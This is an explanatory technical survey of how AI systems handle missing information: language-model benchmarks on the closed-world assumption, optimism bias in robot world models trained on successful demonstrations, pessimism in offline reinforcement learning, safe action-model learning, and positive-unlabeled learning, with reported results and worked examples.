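A test that only compares the probabilities of two sentences doesn't let a model answer that the information is missing. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests whether models can give that answer when, and only when, they should. In one example, a rule allows a team to release a piece of software if it has passed its tests and has approval. The software has passed its tests, but the record doesn't mention approval, and the question is whether the team may release it.

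The answer to a question about a missing fact depends on how complete the record is. It is "unknown" under the open-world assumption and "false" under the closed-world assumption. The *local closed-world assumption* treats the record as complete for only some kinds of fact. If the record lists every permission to release software, a missing permission means "false", but the answer for other missing facts is still "unknown". The prompt specifies which assumption applies, so a model only has to follow it.

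The benchmark has 320 scenarios, each tested under all three rules. The correct answer depends on the rule in 192 of them, while in the other 128 a stated fact or derivation makes the answer the same under every rule. A program that always applied one fixed rule would therefore get 70% of all answers right, so Belardinelli and colleagues also counted how many of the 192 scenarios a model answered correctly under all three rules. The last two columns below show accuracy under the local rule, first for cases where the missing fact should count as false and then for cases where it should stay unknown.

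| Model | All answers | All three rules right | Should be "false" | Should be "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71% | 18% | 5% | 52% |
| Mistral Small | 80% | 28% | 32% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90% | 69% | 50% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 77% | 62% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 96% | 78% | 57% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The three models in the middle of this range never treated a missing fact as false when the local rule left it open. They often made the opposite mistake, answering "unknown" even though, according to the prompt, the relevant part of the record was complete. Mistral Small and Llama 4 Scout made both mistakes.

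Belardinelli and colleagues then asked the models to choose an action: approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. When the complete record meant they should deny the request, five of the six models asked for more information in 21% to 46% of cases. In a version with two sources, one complete for certain facts and one incomplete, DeepSeek V4 Flash treated facts missing from the incomplete source as "false" in 30% of relevant cases. It had not made this mistake in the basic test, so a model that follows the open-world assumption in a simple prompt may not do so when it has to track several sources.

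Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score shows that the task is clear and that a language model can do it. The benchmark did not include models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so its results don't show how often the strongest models of 2026 make these mistakes. Its prompts also follow fixed templates and always include a statement of which facts are complete, which a hospital's robot log lacks.

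## What do robot world models predict when failures are missing from their data?

Robot datasets leave out failures because the people recording them usually keep the attempts that worked and discard the rest. Recordings of a robot picking up cups therefore show many cups rising and hardly any slipping. A world model trained on them may treat failed grasps as impossible and predict that a cup will rise even if the hand barely closes.

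The models in this section mostly take a starting image and a sequence of robot actions and generate a video of what happens next. Training brings their videos closer to recorded ones. Developers use the models to test policies without a robot, choose between actions and create training data. All these uses depend on the model predicting failure when an action would fail.

### How a model can fit the data without using the action

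Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove that a model can fit such data perfectly well while ignoring the robot's actions. Suppose that f(x, a) predicts success from the situation x and the action a, and that the data contain only one action, π(x), for each situation. Now define a second model:

h(x) = f(x, π(x))

If every recorded robot gripped its cup firmly, a model that ignores the action and predicts "the cup rises" has the same training loss as one that predicts "the cup rises if the robot grips it firmly", because they make the same prediction for every example in the data. The models disagree only about untried actions, and passive data can't show which model is right about those.

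A success and a failure recorded in the same situation would distinguish the two models. A model that ignores the action must give both examples the same probability of success. Its total cross-entropy loss for the pair is lowest when that probability is 50%, and is then 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. A model that uses the action can bring this loss close to zero.

The proof shows only that a network can ignore the action. Shared parameters might let it learn the effects of a loose grip from other objects or tasks, so experiments are needed to find out whether it ignores the action in practice.

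### Failing actions with successful predictions

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call the tendency to predict success for failing actions *optimism bias*. They tested 12 model configurations for it by altering successful action sequences in six ways that should cause failure, while keeping the starting image the same. One alteration halves the commands to the hand from 40% of the way through, so that the object should slip. Others open the hand too early, tilt the wrists or make the arm overshoot the object. Some of the models take written instructions instead of motor commands, so for these the researchers described the failure in words, such as a grip of only 0.1 newton.

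A separate vision-language model then compared seven late frames from the original and altered predictions. A case counted as optimism bias if the object was in much the same place or state in both predictions in most of those frames. The failure-preservation score is the percentage of cases without this bias. The table shows this score alongside how often the models completed the task under normal actions.

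| Model | Input | Task completion | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Motor commands | 14% | 48.7% |
| DreamDojo 2B, trained further on the test robot | Motor commands | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo 14B | Motor commands | 18% | 12.8% |
| DreamDojo 14B, trained further on the test robot | Motor commands | 92% | 12.8% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100% | 35.9% |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96% | 56.4% |
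| Wan 2.2 | Text | 92% | 56.4% |
| Wan 2.1 | Text | 58% | 87.2% |

Further training on successful demonstrations made the smaller DreamDojo model much better at normal tasks and worse at predicting failures. The larger model started with a lower score and did not improve. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests each model was tested on about 39 cases, so small differences between scores mean little.

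Wan 2.1 has the highest failure-preservation score but isn't necessarily the most reliable model. In one example it also failed the normal task, so it had no success to repeat under the altered action.

In another case, Wan 2.2's instructions described a robot that grasps a milk carton and tries but fails to lift it. The generated video shows the robot lifting the carton cleanly. All 16 frames that the benchmark checked passed its object-quality test, so a check of visual quality alone would have missed the error.

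The automatic judge agreed with human labels in 87.8% of cases overall, but it found only a third of the cases where people saw optimism bias in Happy Horse. So that model's score of 56.4% may be too high.

A larger problem is that Yang and colleagues assumed, without running them, that their altered actions would fail. Xu and colleagues ran actions with the same six kinds of change on simulated tasks, and 1,196 of the 1,680 altered sequences still succeeded. Even at the highest severity, only 47% failed. The robots, tasks and severity scales differ, so these figures don't give an error rate for MiraBench. But they show that an altered action can still work, and MiraBench would count a model as biased for correctly predicting this.

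*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption by running the same robot policies in a world model and in a reference environment, either a conventional simulator or a real robot. One test used pairs of scenes that look similar, differing for example in where a basket sits, but that produce very different success rates for the same policy in the simulator. For one of the two simulators, seven world models understated this difference in 95.2% of their responses. The models also misjudged how often policies failed through bad planning or bad execution, by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average.

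The benchmark doesn't isolate missing failures as the cause. *RoboFQE* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It trained two world models only on demonstrations, then tested them as policy evaluators. The models' relative error exceeded 100% on several sets of tasks.

### Adding failures from the same situations

Xu and colleagues tried to repair existing models by giving them the missing comparisons. Their method, CureWM, has three steps:

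1. Take a successful demonstration and alter its actions from a certain moment on, at several levels of severity. The actions before that moment stay the same.
2. Run each altered sequence in a simulator or on a robot, and record whether it succeeds.
3. Train the model further on the new successes and failures together with its original data, without changing its design or training objective.

The main test used Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts actions, future images and a *value*, which is higher when success is more likely. The tasks came from LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. The researchers added 242 failures and 580 successes to the training data, all from LIBERO-Goal, one of LIBERO's four task suites. The baseline trained for the same number of steps on the original data alone.

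A value above 0.5 counted as a prediction of success. On 484 new failures from LIBERO-Goal, the baseline predicted success 80% of the time. After the repair, this rate fell to 30%, and three more training runs gave 38% to 43%.

The researchers also measured discrimination with *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows the change from the baseline to the repaired model.

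| Task suite | Failures predicted to succeed | AUROC | Successes predicted to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 80% → 30% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31% → 38% |
| Spatial | 64% → 48% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36% → 35% |
| Object | 54% → 37% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57% → 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

On LIBERO-Goal, the baseline predicted failure for 20% of the failures and 31% of the successes, so it was more likely to warn of failure when the robot succeeded. The repaired model did better, predicting failure for 70% of the failures, although its false alarms also rose to 38% of the successes.

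A model could get part of this improvement by learning that certain alterations usually fail, without judging the individual attempt. But average AUROC still rose from 0.537 to 0.714 within groups of attempts that had the same kind and severity of alteration. The gains came mostly from weak grips, early releases and tilted wrists, with none for shaking movements. False alarms for tilted wrists also rose, from 35% to 68%.

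Most of the test demonstrations were also in the original training data, though their altered versions were not. Only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations new to the model, and those 53 came from just three demonstrations. On these failures, predictions of success fell from 28% to 11%.

### Why lower optimism can be misleading

A model that always predicts failure has no optimism bias, but it is useless for choosing actions. The model came close to this on LIBERO-10, where it predicted success for only 2.5% of failures but also predicted failure for 99.4% of successes. Its AUROC was 0.493, so it distinguished successes from failures no better than chance.

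The scale of the values may explain the false alarms. In training, the target value for a success shrinks by 1% for each remaining step, so it falls below 0.5 when success is 69 or more steps away. LIBERO-10 tasks are long, so even a correct value could fall below the threshold. A lower threshold would reduce the false alarms but would not improve AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

Xu and colleagues also showed that wrong labels can produce the same illusion. They trained a model with every altered sequence labelled as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. On the failures in its training data, this model predicted success only 10% of the time, compared with 17% for the correctly trained model. But it also gave successful actions an average value of 0.147, so the lower figure came mostly from a general bias towards predicting failure. On new failures, it predicted success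 58% of the time, which was worse than the correctly trained model. It therefore matters to run the altered actions instead of assuming that they fail.

### Are all failures equally useful?

The original LIBERO data contained 300 failed attempts among 2,000 records. Repeating these failures more often in training lowered predictions of success on new failures only from 79.5% to 78.3%. The training data may have needed to include both failures and successes from the same situation.

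To test this, Xu and colleagues ran the original robot policy for 8,000 episodes and collected 238 new failures. They then trained one model on 140 of these and another on 140 failures from altered demonstrations, matching the number of failures per task, the successful examples and the amount of training. They measured the *value gap*, the average value of successful actions minus that of failing ones:

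| Added failures | Value of failing actions | Value of successful actions | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| From the robot policy | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| From altered demonstrations | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The policy's own failures lowered the values of both kinds of action by similar amounts. The altered demonstrations mainly lowered the values of failing actions, as one would expect if the model had learned to compare actions in the same situation.

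But the test favoured the altered demonstrations, because the researchers had created the test failures in the same way, with the same kinds of mistake at the same levels of severity. The result therefore doesn't show that altered demonstrations would help more with the failures a robot policy produces in use. Xu and colleagues note that the two sources also differed in the type and timing of failures, so the shared starting actions may not be the only explanation.

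Learning from one kind of failure doesn't always help a model predict others. When the researchers left weak grips or early releases out of the added data, the model still got somewhat better at predicting them. When they left out tilted wrists, its predictions of them improved slightly in one group of tests and got worse in the other.

### Results on a physical robot

The researchers repeated the repair on a task in which a robot arm picks up a cup and puts it down elsewhere. They used Ctrl-World, a video model that doesn't predict value, and trained it on 90 failures, 24 successes with tilted wrists and 31 ordinary successes. They trained the baseline on only the ordinary successes.

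Each prediction was scored by whether its final images were closer to recordings of the successful outcome or the failed one, as measured in a network's internal representation of the images. Across two tests with 30 failing action sequences in total, the baseline's prediction was closer to success in 27 cases and the repaired model's in 10.

Three people who had not worked on the project also watched generated videos from the first test, without knowing which model had made them. For the 15 failing sequences, the majority judged that 8 videos from the model before repair showed success, and none from the repaired model did. For five successful sequences, they judged that all the repaired model's videos showed success, so it had not simply learned to show failures, though five is a very small sample.

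In this experiment, weak grips, early releases and slips failed every time at the severities tested. The test compared these failures with unaltered successes, so a model could do well just by recognising altered actions. A harder test would need altered actions that sometimes succeed, as in the simulated tasks.

The repair also did not carry over to a new object. Training on cup failures before adapting the model to a task with cubes did not help, while training on cube failures did.

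### Better predictions do not always improve control

In LIBERO, repairing the model so that it could predict failures did not visibly improve task success, which averaged 96.8% for the baseline and 96.6% for the repaired model. There was little room for improvement because the original model already succeeded 98.7% of the time.

On another set of simulated household tasks, RoboCasa, a short repair that trained the model on failed grasps made control worse. Success at opening a drawer fell from 28 of 30 attempts to 17, but recovered to 26 with longer training. Cosmos Policy uses one network to predict outcomes and choose actions, so training it on failed sequences can also teach it to produce them. When the researchers stopped it from learning to imitate failed actions, success at opening the drawer rose from 17 to 20 and success at closing a double door from 23 to 30, which suggests that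 imitation caused part of the damage. Using the model to pick the best of several actions did not clearly help.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, did get better control with a different method. They trained world models from scratch with an added objective that separates the predicted futures of two actions when their outcomes differ, even if the images look alike. In a task where the robot pushes a partly hidden object, their method succeeded 74.6% of the time, compared with 65.1% for the best other model. In a kitchen task, the share of planning failures caused by overly optimistic predictions fell from 18.4% to 9.7%.

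These tasks left much more room for improvement than LIBERO, and the researchers changed both the training objective and the comparisons it used. Their method also needs outcome labels, which they took from the simulator. The two studies are therefore compatible. Predicting failures better may help most when a planner relies on those predictions and often makes mistakes.

### Training on failures without running them

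Collecting failures on a real robot can be slow or damaging. *WorldGuide* (2026) collects them in a simulator instead, by disturbing successful attempts and by running partly trained policies that still make realistic mistakes.

*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses its world model to generate a video for each altered action, without running the action. A second model, which learned from human labels to detect visible defects such as an object that rises after the hand has missed it, then scores the video. Training rewards the world model for videos with fewer defects. In tests with 160 altered actions, the share of videos with an implausible interaction between robot and object fell from 48.1% to 6.3%.

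This teaches the model to avoid predicting impossible events, but not necessarily to predict which possible event will happen. If a robot holds a cup with a borderline grip, a video of the cup slipping and a video of it staying in place can both look plausible, and only running the action would show which is correct.

### Predicting errors from data coverage

If missing data cause these errors, it should be possible to predict where a model will make them. Hansen and Wang tested this in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), using a 350-million-parameter model and 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks. Unlike most robot datasets, theirs deliberately included random actions, disturbed expert actions and people playing freely.

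"Hallucination" here means a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen, and there are three kinds. The model may misrepresent the scene before predicting anything, for example by replacing an unfamiliar maze with one from its training data. It may ignore the action it is given. Or its prediction may drift into implausible events, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong.

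The researchers proposed three warning signals that need no labels or extra training:

- *Re-encoding error:* the model turns its predicted internal state into an image and back again. A large change suggests that the state is unlike those it learned to represent.
- *Instability:* the model generates each prediction in several steps. A prediction that keeps changing in the later steps suggests that the model is unsure.
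- *Disagreement:* the model makes the same prediction several times with different random noise, and the signal measures how much the results vary.

They divide each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, because fast-moving scenes would otherwise raise all three. Across about 9,000 new video sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.8 in absolute value with how bad the prediction was.

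The researchers also tested whether the signals could identify tasks with either of two problems. The first was that the model largely ignored the action, meaning that its error rose by less than 10% when it was given actions from other examples. The second was that its predicted video was no more accurate than repeating the last image. The table gives the AUROC for each problem.

| Signal | Action ignored | No better than a still image |
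|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding error | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Disagreement | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance from training examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The signals worked well, but for the second problem the amount of motion alone worked almost as well. The number of training frames barely helped, so the volume of data is a poor guide to whether it covers the right situations and actions. The scores are also for whole tasks, so they do not show that a signal would flag one failing grasp in a task the model otherwise predicts well. The model might confidently predict success for that grasp every time.

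Hansen and Wang then tried to reduce the errors in two ways. The first was to sample every task equally often in training. Before, tasks with long recordings had dominated, and just 20 tasks supplied 26% of the frames. With equal sampling, the model responded more strongly to actions, and its predicted videos improved by 0.88 decibels, or about 18% less squared error per pixel.

The second was to collect 50 new recordings for each of ten unfamiliar tasks, choosing actions with high re-encoding error. A planner that used the model then scored 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.276 before the new data. Recordings of experts or of people playing freely gave 0.362. Random actions gave 0.228 and recordings of the robot doing nothing gave 0.163, both lower than with no new data. Each score comes from only three attempts per task, but the pattern suggests that new recordings help only if they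 cover actions that matter for the task.

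## When is it sensible to treat unseen actions as impossible?

*Offline reinforcement learning* means learning how to act from a fixed record, with no new trials. Without precautions, it tends to overrate actions that the record doesn't contain. Many methods therefore give untried actions a low value, and some treat them as certain to end badly. This can be sensible even if some of those actions would work.

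### Why untried actions look better than they are

Most of these methods estimate a *value function* Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. They build the estimate from one recorded step at a time:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

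Taking the maximum over all actions causes the trouble. Suppose robots have taken two of the three turns at a junction, and these have values of 60 and 65. The network also calculates a value for the third turn, say 90, although no data support it and the turn may end in a wall. The method then takes 90 as the maximum and passes it back to every state that leads to the junction.

This can happen even if the estimates are correct on average. If ten untried actions are all worth 50, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate will average about 65.

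Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called the underlying problem *extrapolation error*. They note that in ordinary reinforcement learning, an inflated value can even be useful. The robot tries the overrated turn, hits the wall, and the new data lower the value, but a robot learning only from a fixed record never gets that correction.

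Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. In one test, two learners used the same algorithm and trained on the same data, but only one had chosen the actions that produced it. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, the data came entirely from a trained expert. The learner soon switched from the expert's actions to others whose values it had overestimated, and its value estimates grew without limit.

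Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy was to restrict the learner to actions similar to those in the data. They proved that, in worlds with a finite number of states and no randomness, this kind of restriction produces a policy at least as good as the recorded one from any recorded state.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

*Pessimism* is a more flexible remedy. It lowers each value according to how uncertain the estimate is:

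pessimistic value = estimated value − uncertainty penalty

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) points out that this reverses a standard exploration technique, which *adds* a bonus for uncertainty so that the learner will try unfamiliar actions.

Suppose robots can reach a ward by three routes. With n independent trips on a route, its true success rate lies within 1.36/√n of the observed share of successful trips at least 95% of the time, so we can use that margin as the penalty.

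| Route | Logged trips | Successes | Estimate | Penalty | Pessimistic value | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 10,000 | 7,000 | 70% | 1.4 | 68.6% | 70% |
| East | 20 | 17 | 85% | 30.4 | 54.6% | 90% |
| West | 3 | 3 | 100% | 78.4 | 21.6% | 50% |

A planner that uses the plain estimates chooses the west route, which had three lucky trips but actually succeeds half the time. The pessimistic planner chooses the main route, which raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. But it rejects the east route, which is the best of the three. If the east route kept succeeding on 90% of trips, just over 40 logged trips would change the planner's choice, but robots that follow the pessimistic planner will never make those trips.

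A fourth route that no robot has tried would get a pessimistic value of 0%, the bottom of its Manski bounds. A route that ends in a wall would get the same value.

### What the guarantee covers

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain what pessimism achieves. If the true rates all lie within their margins, the chosen route can be worse than any other route by at most

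true value of the other route − its pessimistic value

The planner can therefore do at most 1.4 points worse than the main route. It could do up to 35.4 points worse than the east route, and it actually does 20 points worse. The guarantee is strong only for options that the data covers well.

For longer tasks, the corresponding guarantee depends on a coverage number C, the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. If a policy makes a certain turn on 20% of its steps and the data contain it on 2%, C is at least 10. The possible loss compared with that policy grows with √(C/n), so a C of 10 requires ten times as much data as a C of 1 for the same guarantee. If the policy ever takes an action that is missing from the data, C is infinite and this version of the guarantee doesn't limit the loss.

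With pessimism, the data only need to cover one good policy, rather than every policy the learner might choose, including bad ones. Jiang and Xie warn that these results don't carry over fully to deep neural networks, partly because reliable error margins for individual predictions are hard to calculate.

### Unknown actions as a dead end

The extreme form of pessimism assumes that unknown actions lead to disaster, instead of penalizing them. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) first learns a world model from the record, then divides all combinations of state and action into known and unknown. In the model, every unknown combination leads to an extra state called HALT, which has a very low reward and no exit. A planner that uses this model therefore avoids unknown actions.

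The method trains four networks on the same data and treats a combination of situation and action as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a chosen threshold. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts this sharp cut-off with MOPO, a similar method whose penalty grows gradually with uncertainty.

Whether the dead end deters the robot depends on its reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar terminal state with a reward of zero instead of a large negative one. Zero is pessimistic only if the robot could otherwise expect a positive total reward. If every step carried a penalty for energy use and nothing earned a reward, the robot would have a reason to end the trip early.

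Kidambi and colleagues proved that a policy's value in the pessimistic model is approximately a lower limit on its real value. They also showed how much a planner can lose by avoiding unknown actions. With plenty of data and γ = 0.99, the loss could be as much as 90% of the range between the worst and best possible values if the best policy first takes an unknown action after 10 steps, but at most 0.7% if it first does so after 500 steps. In the worst case, no other offline method can do much better.

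In tests on simulated walking and running robots, planning without the dead end often worked about as well as earlier offline methods, but performance could collapse after a few hundred rounds of improvement. Learning was much steadier with the dead end, though the recorded behaviour still limited the result. When Kidambi and colleagues replaced data from a partly trained policy with the same amount of data from random actions, final scores fell by 35% to 73%.

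### Safe action models

In worlds with exact rules, treating unseen actions as impossible can guarantee that a plan works. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) considers a planner that has only records of successful plans and must not fail even once. One of its examples is a team of tiny robots that delivers drugs inside a patient's body and probably couldn't make a new plan if the first one failed.

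The method works out when each action is possible. A *precondition* is a fact that must be true before the action can succeed. If a robot once lifted a box while the door was closed, an open door can't be a precondition for lifting. A fact that was true every time the action succeeded might be a precondition, so the method keeps it. The table follows a robot through four successful lifts. The box starts on the floor each time, so the method always keeps that fact as a precondition.

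| Lift | Lights | Door | Battery | Other preconditions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | open | full | lights on, door open, battery full |
| 2 | on | closed | full | lights on, battery full |
| 3 | on | open | low | lights on |
| 4 | off | open | full | none |

After three lifts with the lights on, the planner will not let the robot lift a box in the dark. A thousand more lifts with the lights on would not change this, but one successful lift in the dark would.

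Keeping the extra precondition also protects against unknown effects. If the lights were on before and after every lift, we can't tell from the record whether lifting has no effect on the lights or switches them on. The difference matters only when the lights are off, and the planner won't use the action then. Any plan it produces will therefore work, which makes the method *sound*.

Juba, Le and Stern (2021) proved in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* that the method learns the model that allows the most plans, out of all those that can be proved safe from the same records. A more permissive model would fail in some world that fits the records equally well.

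But the method can miss plans that would work, so it is not *complete*. Suppose the robot has to fetch a box from a dark storeroom after the first three lifts. If the records include a robot switching on the lights there, the planner can add that step. Otherwise it finds no plan, even though the robot could lift the box in the dark.

Stern and Juba calculated how many recorded plans are enough to make such failures rare:

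m ≥ (2 ln d × |A| / ε) × (|X| + log<sub>2</sub>(2|A| / δ))

Here |A| is the number of actions, |X| is the number of variables describing the world, and d is the largest number of values a variable can have. With probability 1 − δ, the planner will then solve at least a fraction 1 − ε of new solvable tasks, if they come from the same source as the recorded ones. For 20 actions, 30 true-or-false variables, and ε and δ both at 5%, about 22,000 recorded plans are enough.

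Real domains can need far fewer examples. Juba and colleagues learned general rules, such as one for any robot lifting any box, instead of separate rules for each robot and box. For each of twelve standard planning domains, they recovered the true rules from at most two recorded plans.

How strongly does "no plan found" suggest that a task is impossible? Stern and Juba's formulas show that this depends on how many tasks are solvable in the first place. If the planner misses 5% of solvable tasks, the results are:

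| Share of tasks that are solvable | Chance that a task is solvable if the planner finds no plan |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 99% | 83% |

The same planner's failure is therefore good evidence of impossibility in the first case and poor evidence in the last.

The guarantee of safety holds only if actions have predictable results, their preconditions are simple lists of facts, and the records include every relevant fact. If lifting also requires a dry floor and nobody recorded whether the floor was dry, the method can't keep that precondition. If lifting in the dark works half the time, a single success will make the method wrongly drop light as a precondition.

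### The cost of blanket caution

Pessimism gives up any benefit that untried actions might have. Suppose a robot has 100 trips to make to a ward. The known route succeeds 50% of the time, and a new route's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A pessimistic planner always takes the known route and averages 50 successes. A planner that tries the new route ten times and then uses whichever route seems better would average about 60, or 45 if the new route turned out to be blocked.

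The planner that experiments does better on average because it can use what it learns on the remaining 90 trips. With only one trip, both routes would have the same expected success rate. The advantage also depends on assuming that every success rate is equally likely and that failed trips do little harm.

Even someone who cares only about the worst case need not always choose the known route. Jiang and Xie point out that the answer depends on whether one considers the worst result or the worst *regret*, the gap between the chosen option and the best one. In this example, always taking the known route would fall 50 points short of the best choice if the new route is perfect, and always taking the new route would fall 50 points short if it is blocked. Tossing a coin to choose between them limits the expected shortfall to 25 points.

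*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) developed the experimental approach into a method called NEUBAY. It trains 100 world models on the same record and treats each as equally likely to be right. It then looks for the policy with the best average result across these models, whereas a pessimistic method would prepare for the worst of them. The policy has a memory, so it can change its behaviour as new observations show which models fit the real world.

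They first tested the idea on a choice between two options, with data on only one of them. A policy with a large enough penalty always chose the familiar option. A policy without the penalty briefly tried the other option, then settled on the better of the two. It did slightly worse than the penalized policy when the unfamiliar option was bad and clearly better when that option was good.

Removing the penalty makes extrapolation error a danger again. NEUBAY reduces this danger by simulating many steps, often several hundred, before relying on an estimated value. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the value estimate at the end of a simulation keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but less than 1% after 500. When Ni and colleagues made the simulations much shorter, values became far too high and scores on many datasets fell almost to zero.

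They compared NEUBAY with pessimistic methods on 33 datasets from simulated robots. On the scale below, random actions score about 0 and an expert scores about 100.

| Group of tasks | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method with a world model |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (D4RL) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running (NeoRL) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Handling objects (Adroit) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Finding a way through mazes (AntMaze) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

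NEUBAY had a lower average in every group, although each row compares it with the best of many methods. It set new records on seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets of low-quality behaviour, 5 of 7 with medium-quality behaviour and moderate coverage, and only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage.

Ni and colleagues also added penalties of different sizes to NEUBAY and found that no single level of caution was best on every dataset. On the D4RL walking and running tasks, a small penalty left the average score almost unchanged, while the largest reduced it from 80.1 to 57.4. But on one Hopper dataset, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The researchers chose some of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, as is common in this field, but a hospital with only logged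 data could not do that.

### Acting as if something were impossible

A planner can avoid an action without predicting that it will fail. In MOReL, calling an action "unknown" means that nobody can guarantee the model's accuracy for it, though Kidambi and colleagues note that the model may still be accurate there. MOReL's HALT state is a device for choosing actions, not a forecast that a robot entering an untried corridor will be stuck forever.

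NEUBAY handles the same uncertainty without assuming a disaster. When its models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the data, it stops the simulation and uses its estimate of the value from that point on, rather than setting future rewards to zero.

How cautious to be depends on the stakes as well as the probability. If p is the probability that an untried corridor is open, entering it is worthwhile on average when

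p × gain if open > (1 − p) × loss if blocked

Suppose a corridor has a 50% chance of being open, and trying it would save ten minutes if it is open but add five if it is blocked. A robot carrying clean sheets should try it, but one carrying blood for an emergency operation should not if a five-minute delay could kill the patient. Ni and colleagues likewise suggest restoring penalties where safety is critical.

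Treating an unseen action as impossible is most sensible when failure would be severe or irreversible and the data cover a good alternative. It makes less sense when the recorded behaviour is poor, mistakes do little harm and the system can learn from them.

A planner should still store its estimate, its uncertainty and its decision separately. If it keeps only a value of zero for the corridor, anyone later deciding whether the corridor is worth testing can't tell whether a wall blocks it or no robot ever tried it.

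The cautious assumption can differ between two decisions about the same corridor. A robot deciding whether to enter should allow for the corridor being blocked, while one driving past the entrance should allow for it being open, because another robot might come out. If the planner records the corridor as impassable, the first robot is safe, but the second may not slow down.

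## Can learning from positive and unlabeled examples avoid the mistake?

A log of completed trips shows that some corridors are passable, but it doesn't list impassable ones. Many records have this form. A wildlife database lists the places where people saw a species, and *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) points out that the other places are unlabeled rather than truly negative. The species may live there too. Demonstrations show permitted ways of doing a task, and databases mostly store true statements.

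*Positive-unlabeled learning* trains a classifier from examples known to be positive and others whose class is unknown. The simplest approach labels all the unknown examples negative, which amounts to the closed-world assumption. Positive-unlabeled methods instead try to estimate how many of the unknown examples are positive.

### Correcting for missing labels

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 doorways of one type. Robots can pass through 900 of them, and the log contains a random 20% of those, or 180. A classifier trained to separate logged doorways from unlogged ones will score this type 0.18. If a planner takes the score as the probability that a doorway is passable, it will reject the whole type, although 90% of these doorways are passable.

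In 2008, Elkan and Noto, in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, introduced a simple correction. Only positive examples can have a label, so for an example with features x,

P(labeled | x) = P(positive | x) × P(labeled | positive, x)

If every positive has the same chance c of getting a label, the last factor is c, and

P(positive | x) = P(labeled | x) / c

Here c is 0.2, so a score of 0.18 means a probability of 0.9. The planner can keep the same classifier and accept any doorway that scores above 0.1 instead of 0.5.

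Before anyone checks the log, a doorway of this type has a 90% chance of being passable. Of the 820 doorways not in the log, 720 (88%) are passable, so a doorway's absence from the log is very weak evidence that it is blocked.

The difficulty is that the data don't reveal c. As *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains, a missing label can mean either that positives are rare or that few positives get labels. The same score of 0.18 fits all of these cases:

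| Share of positives that get a label (c) | Probability that the doorway is passable |
|---|---|
| 100% | 18% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 20% | 90% |

A common solution is to assume that the highest-scoring examples are certainly positive, so if the highest score is 0.2, c is also 0.2. This assumption produces the highest probabilities the scores allow, because any lower value of c would give some examples a probability above 1. If the top-scoring doorways are actually passable only half the time, the true value of c is 0.4, and every corrected probability is twice as high as it should be, which causes the opposite error of treating the impossible as possible.

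### When labeling is not random

The correction assumes that labeled examples are a random sample of all positives. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) calls this assumption *selected completely at random* and describes it as the basis of most methods in the field.

Customer ratings often break this assumption. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) notes that very active customers are more likely than others to leave the positive ratings that serve as labels. Suppose half the customers are active and half are quiet, and each has a 50% chance of liking a film. Active customers rate 40% of the films they like, and quiet ones 2%, so their scores are 0.20 and 0.01. Dividing by the average labeling rate of 21% gives an estimated 95% chance that an active customer likes the film and 5% for a quiet one.

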